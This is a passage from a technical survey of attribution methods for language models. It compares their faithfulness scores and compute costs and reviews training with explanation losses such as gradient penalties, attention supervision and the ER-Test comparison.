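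| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B, attention fixed | Mistral 7B, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.603 | 0.575 | 0.553 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.595 | 0.582 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.601 | 0.571 | 0.541 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.590 | 0.584 | 0.551 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.278 | 0.307 | 0.619 | 0.569 | 0.542 |
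| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.593 | 0.566 | 0.527 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.593 | 0.574 | 0.533 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 0.333 | 0.510 | 0.482 | 0.476 |

No method is best in every case. Grad-ELLM ranks first on the two smaller models, attention ranks first on the large one, and DeepLIFT and the plain gradient rank first when the attention weights are fixed. Grad-ELLM had an advantage because Huang and Chan used these same measures to choose its number of layers for each model and dataset.

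Random scores still do surprisingly well. On Llama 8B they beat every established method in the table, even though all methods now keep the same number of words. On Mistral they had the best comprehensiveness on all five datasets, averaging 0.548 against 0.491 for Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads its attention more evenly over the text, so that removing words at random does more damage, but they didn't test this. Elsewhere they argue that the corrected measures don't simply reward evenly spread scores, because random scores do poorly, which their main results contradict.

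Random scores have the lowest sufficiency on both models only when the attention weights are fixed. This suggests that zero vectors disturb the attention step, which hides much of the difference between good scores and random ones. But fixing the weights ignores any word that matters because it directs attention to other words, so the test should favour methods that also treat the attention weights as fixed, such as CP-LRP and DecompX.

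Dividing by D₀ causes another problem with the comprehensiveness scores. On BoolQ with Llama 8B, Grad-ELLM averaged 2.46 and random scores averaged 2.38. A value above 1 means that removing some of the tokens changed the output more than removing all of them. The empty text is therefore a poor baseline on this dataset, where the model may favour the same answer without any text. Values this large also dominate an average over datasets. Given these problems, Grad-ELLM's overall lead over random scores on Llama 8B, 1.115 against 1.078, is too small to mean much.

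Researchers can check zeroing against other kinds of alteration. Jantsch and colleagues compared how LTP and activation patching rank attention heads. Activation patching overwrites part of the model's internal state with values from a run on another text. They used sentences where the model has to work out who received an object. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 among the heads with a clear effect, but only 0.39 over all 1,024 heads, because about 900 had almost no effect and small errors determined their order. A similar check for words would need pairs of natural texts that differ only in the words under test.

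### Generated answers and attribution graphs

For generated text, the measured output can be a whole sequence of tokens. Huang and Chan tested attribution methods on two tasks, answering questions about short stories and continuing Wikipedia biographies, and calculated their measures at every fifth generated token. On Llama 8B, DeepLIFT had the highest sufficiency for the stories (0.313, against 0.308 for Grad-ELLM), while Grad-ELLM had the highest for the biographies (0.194, against 0.175 for random scores). On Llama 70B, the plain gradient scored highest for the stories and attention for the biographies. The ranking of methods is no more stable for generated text than for classification.

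Long answers add another difficulty because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model solving a word problem first writes "Anna has 12 apples", using the first sentence of the prompt, and then bases its final answer mainly on what it just wrote. Attribution for the final answer alone gives the first sentence of the prompt little credit, because the model no longer needs to use it directly.

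Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE for tracing such chains. For each generated sentence, they use an ordinary attribution method to score all the sentences before it, including those the model wrote. Then they set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The result is a graph in which each sentence has weighted links to the earlier ones.

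Suppose the intermediate sentence gets 0.8 from the first prompt sentence and 0.2 from the second. The final answer gets 0.1 and 0.2 from these two directly and 0.7 from the intermediate sentence. CAGE adds up the contributions along every path:

first prompt sentence: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66

second prompt sentence: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34

The direct scores alone would have ranked the second sentence above the first. If A is the matrix of all the links, the general formula is A(I − A)⁻¹, which sums paths of every length.

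Walker and Ewetz tested this with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the probability of the original output. Tracing the chains gave a better deletion curve than direct scores in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on mathematical word problems and 11% on the other two tasks, listing facts from the prompt and answering multi-step questions. The 120 results aren't independent, because they share texts and use two closely related measures, and Walker and Ewetz were testing their own method. Still, the consistency across five underlying methods is good evidence that the intermediate text matters.

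In the same experiments, two perturbation methods did better than Integrated Gradients for direct scores on the multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B. The area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.474 for Integrated Gradients, 0.341 for leaving out one sentence at a time and 0.358 for ReAGent. Leaving out sentences had an advantage because it used the same end-of-sequence token as the test. But ReAGent did nearly as well with realistic replacements, so the shared token can't explain most of the gap with Integrated Gradients. Walker and Ewetz had to average Integrated Gradients' token scores over each sentence, which may have put the method at a disadvantage in a test that removes whole sentences.

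They also tried a test with a known answer. They inserted the text "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of word problems and checked whether each original sentence got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. With four original sentences, for example, each should get between 0.125 and 0.375. CAGE improved the result in 17 of 20 cases. The largest gain was for ReAGent on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the proportion of sentences in this range rose from 0.196 to 0.458. The test assumes that all the original sentences matter about equally, so a method that spreads credit evenly among them scores well even if the model didn't use every sentence.

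CAGE works best when it discards negative scores. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them, without rescaling, could make the totals grow very large or change sign from step to step. Without negative scores, however, the graph can't show that a sentence counted against the answer. CAGE can also credit the wrong sentence, for the same reason as attention rollout. If the intermediate sentence contains a number from the first prompt sentence and a name from the second, and the final answer uses only the name, CAGE still gives most of the credit to the first sentence, because the 0.8 and 0.2 apply to the intermediate sentence as a whole.

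## Time and memory costs

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain once the model has made its prediction, while a perturbation-based method may run the model thousands of times for a single explanation. The difference hardly matters when inspecting ten predictions, but it can make the slower methods unusable on a large model, a long document or a whole training set.

### Counting model runs

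For a text of 200 tokens, the main methods need these runs:

| Method | Runs for one explanation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention, rollout | None beyond the prediction itself | Internals |
| DecompX | 1 forward pass, with many more vectors than usual | Internals |
| Plain gradient, Input×Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward | Derivatives |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward and 1 modified backward | Internals |
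| Integrated Gradients | 16 to 1,000 forward and as many backward | Derivatives |
| Value Zeroing | Equivalent of about 200 forward | Internals |
| Leave-one-out | 201 forward | Outputs |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | A number the user chooses, often 100 to 3,000 forward | Outputs |
| Exact Shapley values | 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ forward | Outputs |

Value Zeroing recomputes one layer each time it zeroes a token's value vector. It does this for every token in every layer, so the total computation equals about 200 complete passes through the model.

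The amount of computation in a pass depends on the model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the standard estimate that a forward pass takes about 2PT arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. For 200 tokens, that is about 44 billion operations for BERT and 3.2 trillion for a model with 8 billion parameters. All 201 passes of leave-one-out on BERT therefore take fewer operations than three forward passes of the larger model.

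A backward pass that computes only the derivatives with respect to the input takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because it multiplies by the same matrices in reverse order. It also gives scores for every layer. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a perturbation-based method has to alter each layer separately to score the parts inside a model. Perturbation uses less memory, however, because a forward pass can discard each layer's vectors once the next layer has used them, while a backward pass needs them again.

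### Measured times

Huang and Chan timed eight methods on film reviews, using one graphics processor (GPU) with 48 GB of memory. These are the average seconds per review:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
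| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

On Llama, Input×Gradient takes twice as long as attention, as expected from the number of runs each needs. Grad-ELLM also needs derivatives but is almost as fast as attention, possibly because its backward pass can stop at the lowest layer the method uses.

Integrated Gradients takes about 10 times as long as Input×Gradient, rather than 16 times, because its steps don't depend on each other and a GPU can process several at once. Huang and Chan ran them in groups of eight. Its position in the table depends on the number of steps. Its inventors recommend up to 300, which at the same speed per step would take about two minutes per review on Llama, longer than Value Zeroing takes.

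ReAGent's time of 17.5 seconds also depends on a setting. Huang and Chan stopped it after at most 32 rounds because it was so slow, whereas Zhao and Shan's runs averaged more than 100. Without that limit, it could take several times longer. The limit may also help explain why ReAGent did hardly better than random scores in Huang and Chan's deletion tests. If so, ReAGent might do better with more rounds.

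In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) timed 13 established methods on BERT-base. Attention took 0.05 seconds per text, rollout 0.07, LRP 0.35, SHAP 0.94, Integrated Gradients 5.1 and LIME 8.3. SHAP was about nine times faster than LIME, but both can work by running the model on sampled masks, so they probably used different numbers of samples. Integrated Gradients took nearly as long on BERT as on Llama, which has about 70 times as many parameters. These times are useful for comparing methods within one study, but settings, hardware and software vary too much to compare times between studies.

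Achtibat and colleagues say AttnLRP needs about as much computation as a single backward pass, plus some element-wise operations. This is consistent with Mihaila's timings, in which older versions of LRP took about as long as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses ordinary derivatives, so LRP's special rules seem to add little time.

### Why decomposition runs out of memory

An ordinary forward pass on n tokens keeps n vectors per layer. DecompX needs only one pass too, but it keeps n² vectors per layer, one for every pair of tokens. The following calculation is for a 786-token review, a width of 768 and 4 bytes per number:

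ordinary vectors: 786 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 2.4 MB per layer

decomposed vectors: 786 × 786 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.9 GB per layer

The feed-forward network temporarily widens each vector to 3,072 numbers, which raises the second figure to about 7.6 GB. ALTI needs as many vectors as DecompX within a layer, but it reduces each one to a single number before moving to the next layer.

These numbers are consistent with what Ferreira and colleagues found using long film reviews, which average 786 tokens, with a maximum of 1,024. On an Nvidia A100, a GPU with 40 or 80 GB of memory, ALTI and DecompX either ran out of memory or took too long, even with only two reviews at a time. By the same calculation, the widened vectors for two reviews of the maximum length would fill about 26 GB, before counting any copies the software makes. Smaller batches need less memory but leave much of the GPU idle, so processing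 all the reviews takes longer.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore left both methods out of their analysis of the long reviews. They annotated 50 restaurant and business reviews of at most about 150 tokens so that they could run all six techniques on some out-of-domain texts. At that length the decomposed vectors take only about 69 MB per layer.

The problem is much worse for long prompts in current decoders. Decoders need only half the pairs, since no token uses information from later ones, but a 10,000-token prompt in a model of width 4,096 would still need about 410 GB per layer with 2-byte numbers. Backward methods, such as AttnLRP and Layer-wise Target Propagation, avoid this because they propagate one vector per position instead of one per pair.

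### Long contexts

The computation needed for leave-one-out grows quickly with text length, because a longer text needs more passes and each pass is longer. A context of 100 sentences requires 100 passes over 99 sentences each, or 9,900 sentences in total. Liu and colleagues combine several ways of reducing this computation.

The first is caching, which works for decoders but not for BERT, whose vectors also depend on later tokens. When sentence 60 is removed, the model can reuse its computations for sentences 1 to 59 and recompute only the later ones. This halves the number of sentences processed to 4,950 and changes the scores only by rounding error. In practice, the speed-up was about 1.6 times.

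Another technique removes whole paragraphs first. If the 100 sentences form 10 paragraphs, the first stage makes 10 passes over 90 sentences. The user then joins the two highest-scoring paragraphs into a short text and makes 20 passes over 19 sentences. The total is 900 + 380 = 1,280 sentences, an almost eightfold saving. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The assumption would fail for a paragraph that states the decisive fact twice, because removing either sentence alone would change little.

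The largest savings come from using a smaller model of the same family to compute how likely the large model's response is with and without each sentence. Sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter version still correlated at 0.88. The small model can also shortlist passages for the large model to rescore. The 8-billion-parameter model's top 10 passages included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

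Liu and colleagues report that combining these techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Computing the scores then took about a thirtieth as long as generating the response. They also found that their system matched the accuracy of ContextCite, which fits a linear model to randomly reduced contexts, while using several orders of magnitude less computation. But they measured accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, which their system is designed to approximate and ContextCite isn't. Like leave-one-out itself, their system also fails to detect redundant evidence.

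Small models may be good substitutes for a large model when scoring passages in question answering, since any competent model should rely on the passage that contains the answer. There is less reason to trust scores from a smaller model in the same family when the large model is suspected of depending on a passage in an unusual way. Rescoring the smaller model's shortlist with the large model helps only if that passage is on the shortlist.

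### Long answers

For generated text, the time and memory needed also depend on whether the user wants one set of scores for the whole answer or a separate set for each of its tokens. To explain the total log-probability of a 150-token answer to a 20-sentence prompt, Input×Gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, and leave-one-out over sentences needs 21 forward passes.

When each answer token gets its own scores, the order is reversed. Each forward pass of leave-one-out returns the probabilities of all 150 answer tokens, so the same 21 passes are enough. A backward pass starts from a single number, so Input×Gradient needs 150 backward passes, and Integrated Gradients with 16 steps needs 2,400. Perturbation can therefore require less computation when there are few units to remove and the answer is long.

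Batching reduces the number of backward passes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes this for LRP, in a procedure that traces influence between the layers of a model. Each pass handles B targets, where B is limited by memory, so n targets need n/B passes, rounded up, instead of n. With B = 10, 150 passes become 15. Each pass does ten times as much arithmetic, so the total stays the same, but the user waits less if the GPU has spare capacity.

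### Explainers that learn to give scores

Another option, called amortisation, is to train a second network, the explainer, to produce the scores. This moves most of the computation from individual explanations to a single training run. For example, if a Shapley estimate takes 1,000 forward passes per text, computing estimates for 5,000 training texts takes 5 million passes. If the explainer then takes about one pass per text, it saves computation overall after roughly 5,000 explanations. However, the explainer can't be more reliable than the estimates it learned from, and it may do worse on texts unlike those in its training set.

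Mihaila's ExpNet learns from human rationales. For each token, it takes the attention weights to and from the classification token in all 12 heads of BERT's last layer, 24 weights in total. A network with 417 parameters turns these weights into a score. ExpNet processed 13.9 texts per second, compared with 19.2 for plain attention and 0.12 for LIME, so it was about 116 times faster than LIME.

Much of ExpNet's cost lies in the annotations. Two of the three datasets had no word-level rationales, so Mihaila had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotate the training texts, and stopped at about 6,000 film-review sentences because of the expense. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two datasets at a time and tested it on the third. It matched human rationales better than all 13 established methods on each dataset, with F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.47. The win on sentences with grammatical errors means little,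 because the established methods had to select 15 words there, often the whole sentence, and random selection beat all of them.

ExpNet's more important limitation is that it learns which words people would mark, so its scores can be plausible without being faithful. An explainer trained on Shapley estimates is instead meant to reflect the model's own behaviour. The training objective of UNIREX, the learned extractor in the comparison by Joshi and colleagues, can include faithfulness, plausibility or both.

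### The extra cost inside training

At the speed Mihaila measured, LIME would take almost 17 days to compute the 173,000 sets of scores in Ferreira and colleagues' longest training configuration. Searching for good settings also multiplies any extra computing time, and Ferreira and colleagues considered 18 combinations of learning rate, training length and λ for each guided technique.

Training with an explanation loss requires computing the scores and differentiating them with respect to the model's parameters. This is easy for attention because the weights are an ordinary intermediate result of the forward pass, so the usual backward pass can start from the classification loss and the explanation loss together. Rollout adds some matrix products but still needs only first derivatives. Ferreira and colleagues write out its derivative, which has an extra term at each layer that passes the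 training signal to the attention weights below.

Training on Input×Gradient scores requires differentiating the model's output twice, because the scores already contain a derivative. Take a model with one parameter w and one input x, whose logit is f = (wx)². The derivative with respect to x is 2w²x, so the score is 2w²x². Adjusting w then requires the derivative of this score with respect to w, which is 4wx². In a real model, the software records the first backward pass and then runs a second one through it.

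A training step that uses Input×Gradient takes about twice as much computation as a normal one, by a rough count of matrix multiplications. If a forward pass takes 1 unit, the backward pass in ordinary training takes 2, because it computes derivatives with respect to both the vectors and the parameters, for a total of 3. With Input×Gradient, the forward pass and the first backward pass take 1 unit each, and backpropagating through both takes 4, for a total of 6. The step also takes more memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of both passes.

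By the same count, Integrated Gradients with 16 steps takes about 96 units of computation, or 32 times as much as an ordinary training step. Leave-one-out needs no second derivatives, but training has to backpropagate through every altered copy of the text. A 25-token sentence, the average length in Ferreira and colleagues' training data, requires 26 copies and 26 times the computation of an ordinary step. On sentences this short, leave-one-out would take slightly less computation than Integrated Gradients, though both take far more than attention.

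Decomposition methods need only first derivatives, but training requires keeping the decomposed vectors of every layer in memory until the backward pass. In a 12-layer encoder of BERT's size, these vectors, including the wider ones inside the feed-forward layers, would take about 25 GB for a batch of 32 sentences with 65 tokens each. That would fit on an 80 GB GPU, so memory alone might not rule out DecompX as a guided technique for short sentences. A single 786-token review would need about 114 GB.

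## Attribution methods as a training signal

Researchers use the explanation loss for two purposes. Some use it to make a model ignore particular features, such as the names of ethnic groups in hate-speech classification, by penalising any non-zero score on them. Others use it to make all the scores for each training text match a rationale for that text.

### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the plain gradient on features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Let Aₙd be 1 if feature d is irrelevant for training example n, and 0 otherwise. If ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, the explanation loss is

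Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

They could also have trained the model to have large gradients on the relevant features. They decided against it because gradients should often be small when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Summing the log-probabilities of all the classes keeps the penalty from vanishing on confident predictions. With two classes and a single logit, the gradient of this sum is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the logit. At p = 0.99 this factor is −0.98, whereas the factor for the probability itself is about 0.01. But the penalty is still zero where the logit is flat, so marking "superb" as irrelevant in the two-word classifier would add nothing to the loss when both words are present.

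The main test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the digit determined the shade of the square, and in the test images the shade was random. Ordinary training gave 55% accuracy on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Penalising gradients on the squares raised accuracy to about 96%. This is good evidence that the network stopped relying on the squares, because it is based on predictions rather than another set of attribution scores.

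The experiment also shows that λ is hard to choose, because validation images with the same squares would favour a model that uses them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the classification and explanation losses are about the same size, and found that a value ten times too large or too small made little difference. They used no human annotations in their experiments on text.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied the idea to a classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments. Their classifier, a convolutional network, gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. They drew up a list of identity words and added the loss

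λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the Integrated Gradients score of a listed word and the target tᵢ is 0. With λ = 1,000,000, even a score of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss. Unlike the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients would give this penalty something to reduce for "superb" in the two-word classifier.

After training, the two sentences had probabilities of 0.141 and 0.144. This table compares the method with replacing every identity word by one special token:

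| Training | F1 on Wikipedia comments | AUC on template sentences | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Identity words replaced | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The template sentences put different identity words into the same context, such as "Being … is wonderful". AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. The false-positive gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity word's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The penalty removed nearly all of this gap and avoided the loss of F1 caused by replacing the identity words. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the classifier also disregards an identity word when someone uses it as an insult.

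They also tried a target of 1 for a list of toxic words. This helped considerably when they trained on only 1% or 5% of the data, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew. At 1% and 5%, simply flagging every comment that contained a listed word worked even better.

Using 50 steps for Integrated Gradients lengthened training from 1 minute to 30 minutes. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes expected gradients, a faster variant that can use a single random point between the input and a random training example. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors tend to average out over many training steps.

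### Supervising attention

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, supervised the attention weights of BERT's top layer. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often learn to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone, which works badly on other datasets.

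One training pair has the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed". An annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. The relevant tokens are therefore "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog", and each gets a target of 0.25. The total loss is

classification loss + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where aₕᵢ is the attention that the classification token gives to token i in head h, dᵢ is the target, and H is the number of supervised heads. Supervising the 3 most responsive of the 12 heads worked better than supervising all of them, possibly because the other heads remained free to do different work.

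The next table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns are averages over 25 training runs:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Supervised attention | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MNLI | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | – |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | – |

SNLI-hard contains the pairs that a model can't solve from the hypothesis alone, and MNLI comes from other sources. HANS contains sentences on which common grammatical shortcuts fail, and people wrote ANLI to be difficult for models. The gains were small, and there was none on ANLI. With DeBERTa, a stronger encoder, the gain on SNLI was 0.1 points.

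The shuffled targets show that the benefit of supervising attention depends on which words it favours. But the particular words in the explanations may not have mattered. Shuffling moves attention from nouns and verbs to words like "the", so targets on randomly chosen nouns and verbs might have done nearly as well as the real ones.

When Stacey and colleagues supervised three heads in the top layer, the share of attention going to the premise in the layer below also rose, from 31% to 55%. This suggests that supervision affected more than the supervised weights, though the result is still a measurement of attention and not of what determined the answer.

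*Interpretations are useful* (2019) uses a different vector-based method, contextual decomposition. This method splits the network's internal vectors into a part due to a chosen group of features and a remainder. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between the group's score and a target set by the user. Contextual decomposition needs a separate rule for each type of layer, which makes it difficult to use in attention-based networks.

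### Regularising occlusion scores

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used perturbation to address a similar problem to Liu and Avci's. Their BERT classifier, trained on posts from the social network Gab, flagged news articles merely because they contained words such as "Muslim" or "black". For each of 25 such words, they penalise the square of its attribution score φ:

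total loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²

The experiments used two attribution scores. The occlusion score takes the difference between the hate and non-hate logits (hate minus non-hate) and measures how much it changes when padding tokens replace the word. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) averages this change over several versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the nearby words.

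The averaging matters because a group name can be harmless in most contexts and still be important in a hateful one. Suppose removing the name changes the score by 2 in a hateful sentence, but by 0 in nine other contexts sampled from the language model. The SOC score, averaged over all ten, is 0.2. The squared penalty is then 0.04, compared with 4 for plain occlusion, so the model can keep using the combination of the name and its context.

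The results are averages over ten runs, in per cent:

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The articles come from the New York Times, and Kennedy and colleagues assume that none is hate speech. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on them, so both columns are needed to judge a method. The stronger SOC penalty does as well as removing group names on the articles and better on Gab. Its gain on the articles is large, but the weaker penalty's 1.6-point F1 gain is within the variation between runs.

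Perturbation was computationally practical here because the loss uses scores only for the listed words, and few of them occur in any one text. Matching a full rationale would require a score for every word.

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) reduces the computation needed to score every feature. Its models answer questions about pictures, and the features are boxes around the objects. Because a training step doesn't need a complete explanation, it can score one or two boxes and leave the others for later steps.

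They also show how to train on Kernel SHAP scores. The linear fit behind these scores has the solution

s = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWY

where the rows of Z are the masks, W contains their weights, and Y contains the changes in the model's output. The scores are a fixed linear function of Y, so the training signal can pass through them to the model.

But the plain gradient gave the best results in the final comparison, so the published system uses it. Accuracy on development data was 72.55% with the plain gradient, 72.43% with expected gradients and 71.92% with keep-one-in, a perturbation method that scores a box by hiding all the others. Keep-one-in gave a weaker training signal than the gradient even though it had done slightly better in deletion tests of faithfulness.

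VisFIS adds four losses to the ordinary classification loss. These train the model to answer correctly from the image boxes people marked, be uncertain when it sees only the other boxes, give the unmarked boxes attribution scores near zero, and produce scores that resemble the human ones. On artificial scenes with a different mix of questions and answers from the training data, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%, while random annotations lowered it to 33.3%. Hiding random boxes during training, without annotations, raised accuracy to 39.1%, about a third of the full gain.

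Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one loss at a time. Accuracy fell to 39.6% with random annotations for the loss that matches human scores, but was 44.2% with random annotations for the loss that pushes unmarked boxes towards zero. The benefit of the second loss therefore didn't depend on which boxes people had marked.

### From marked words to targets

A rationale is usually a list of zeros and ones, but attention weights must add up to 1, so the two can't match if an annotator marks more than one word. With ten marked words, the absolute differences between the weights and the rationale add up to at least 9. Dividing the rationale by the number of marked words makes it add up to 1 too. Ferreira and colleagues do this for top-layer attention and rollout, but leave the rationale binary for Input×Gradient, whose scores needn't add up to a fixed total.

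Both kinds of target treat all the marked words as equally important. If "truly" and "wonderful" are marked, a model that relies mainly on "wonderful" gets a penalty even though it uses only words from the rationale.

Annotators may also disagree about which words to mark. *HateXplain* (2020), the first hate speech benchmark with word-level rationales, averages their marks for each word and applies a softmax to produce attention targets, according to *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026). In posts labelled normal, every word gets the same target. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the model's attention and these targets.

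A plain softmax produces rather flat targets. In a 20-word post where all the annotators mark the same two words, each marked word gets about 0.12 and each of the others 0.04, so 77% of the target attention is on unmarked words. Dividing the annotators' averages by 0.2 before the softmax would raise the two marked words to 0.47 each. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) criticises attention supervision more generally for assuming a single rationale chosen by majority vote, because people can reasonably disagree about which words make a post hateful.

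### Measuring the mismatch

The earlier example, "a truly wonderful little film", had the target r = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the scores s = (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3). The main losses, in the form that Joshi and colleagues use, give:

| Loss | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)² | 0.056 |
| Absolute error | (1/n) Σ abs(sᵢ − rᵢ) | 0.20 |
| KL divergence | (1/n) Σ rᵢ log(rᵢ/sᵢ) | 0.18 |
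| Order loss | Σ over marked words of min(sᵢ/m − 1, 0)² | 0.44 |

In the order loss, m is the highest score of any unmarked word, here 0.3 for "film". The loss values are on different scales, so changing the loss means choosing λ again.

Squared error penalizes the largest errors most heavily, here those on "truly" and "film". KL divergence has no term for unmarked words, because their target is 0. This is not a problem for attention, because the weights sum to 1 and raising those of the marked words lowers the others. If the scores have no fixed sum, the loss does not penalize high scores on unmarked words.

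*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) introduces the order loss for rationales made automatically from word lists. Such lists miss some important words, so the loss only requires each marked word to score higher than every unmarked one. For a 30-word text with 5 marked words, comparing every marked word with every unmarked word would take 125 comparisons, but comparing each marked word with the highest unmarked score takes only 5. The requirement is weak, because even nearly equal scores such as (0.19, 0.21, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20) can satisfy it completely.

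### ER-Test

In ER-Test, Joshi and colleagues compared these choices. They trained BigBird on short film reviews and tested it on Amazon, Yelp and long film reviews. For natural language inference, they trained on e-SNLI, which is SNLI with explanations, and tested on MNLI. They combined three guided techniques with six losses and trained each model three times. They left out perturbation methods because of the computation required.

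These are the results with absolute error, as accuracy for reviews and F1 for inference, in per cent:

| Guided technique | Short film reviews (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input×Gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
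| UNIREX (learned) | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

Joshi and colleagues found no significant in-domain gain, although Input×Gradient raised the average F1 on e-SNLI by 2.6 to 2.9 points with five of the six losses. Out of domain, attention generally did best on reviews and Input×Gradient on inference. UNIREX was unreliable, perhaps because Joshi and colleagues hadn't trained it to be faithful.

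Attention and Input×Gradient also helped on contrast sets, in which people edit a text slightly so that its label changes. The model has to classify the original and every edited version correctly. On film reviews it did so 73.9% of the time after ordinary training, 81.5% with Input×Gradient and 81.3% with attention.

The best loss depended on the task. Absolute error was the most reliable on reviews. With Input×Gradient, the order loss gave the highest F1 on MNLI (55.3) but lowered accuracy on long film reviews to 84.5%.

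Small differences in these results mean little. The model without rationales had a standard deviation of 6.8 points on long film reviews, over only three runs. The Huber loss, one of the six, gives another reason for caution. Joshi and colleagues define it as half the squared error whenever the mean absolute error is below 1, as it practically always is for scores and targets between 0 and 1. Switching between the two losses is therefore the same as changing λ by a factor of two. Yet with UNIREX, accuracy on Yelp was 82.3% with squared error and 89.9% with the Huber loss.

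Rationales from general lists of sentiment words worked about as well as rationales marked in individual texts, and they don't require annotating each text. With Input×Gradient and absolute error, they gave 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews. However, they did worse on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling names.

Joshi and colleagues also estimate that 30 minutes spent marking rationales helps about as much as 24 hours spent labelling new texts. At the speeds they measured, annotators would mark 16 rationales in the 30 minutes and label 615 texts in the 24 hours. Results on the contrast sets give the estimate little support. The model got 71.8% of the sets completely right with no extra annotation, 72.2% with the 16 rationales and 71.6% with the 615 labels, with standard deviations of 4 to 9 points.

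By 2022, the usual explanation for the out-of-domain gains was that the training made models rely more on the words people consider relevant. VisFIS found that the link between accuracy and agreement with human annotations depended on whether the attribution scores were faithful. When the scores for a picture were faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if they closely matched the annotations and about 12.5% of the time if they hardly matched. When the scores were unfaithful, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. Later controls called the usual explanation into question for text, because Ferreira and colleagues found that models could improve out of domain without relying more on the marked words.

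## Whether training on attributions changes what the model relies on

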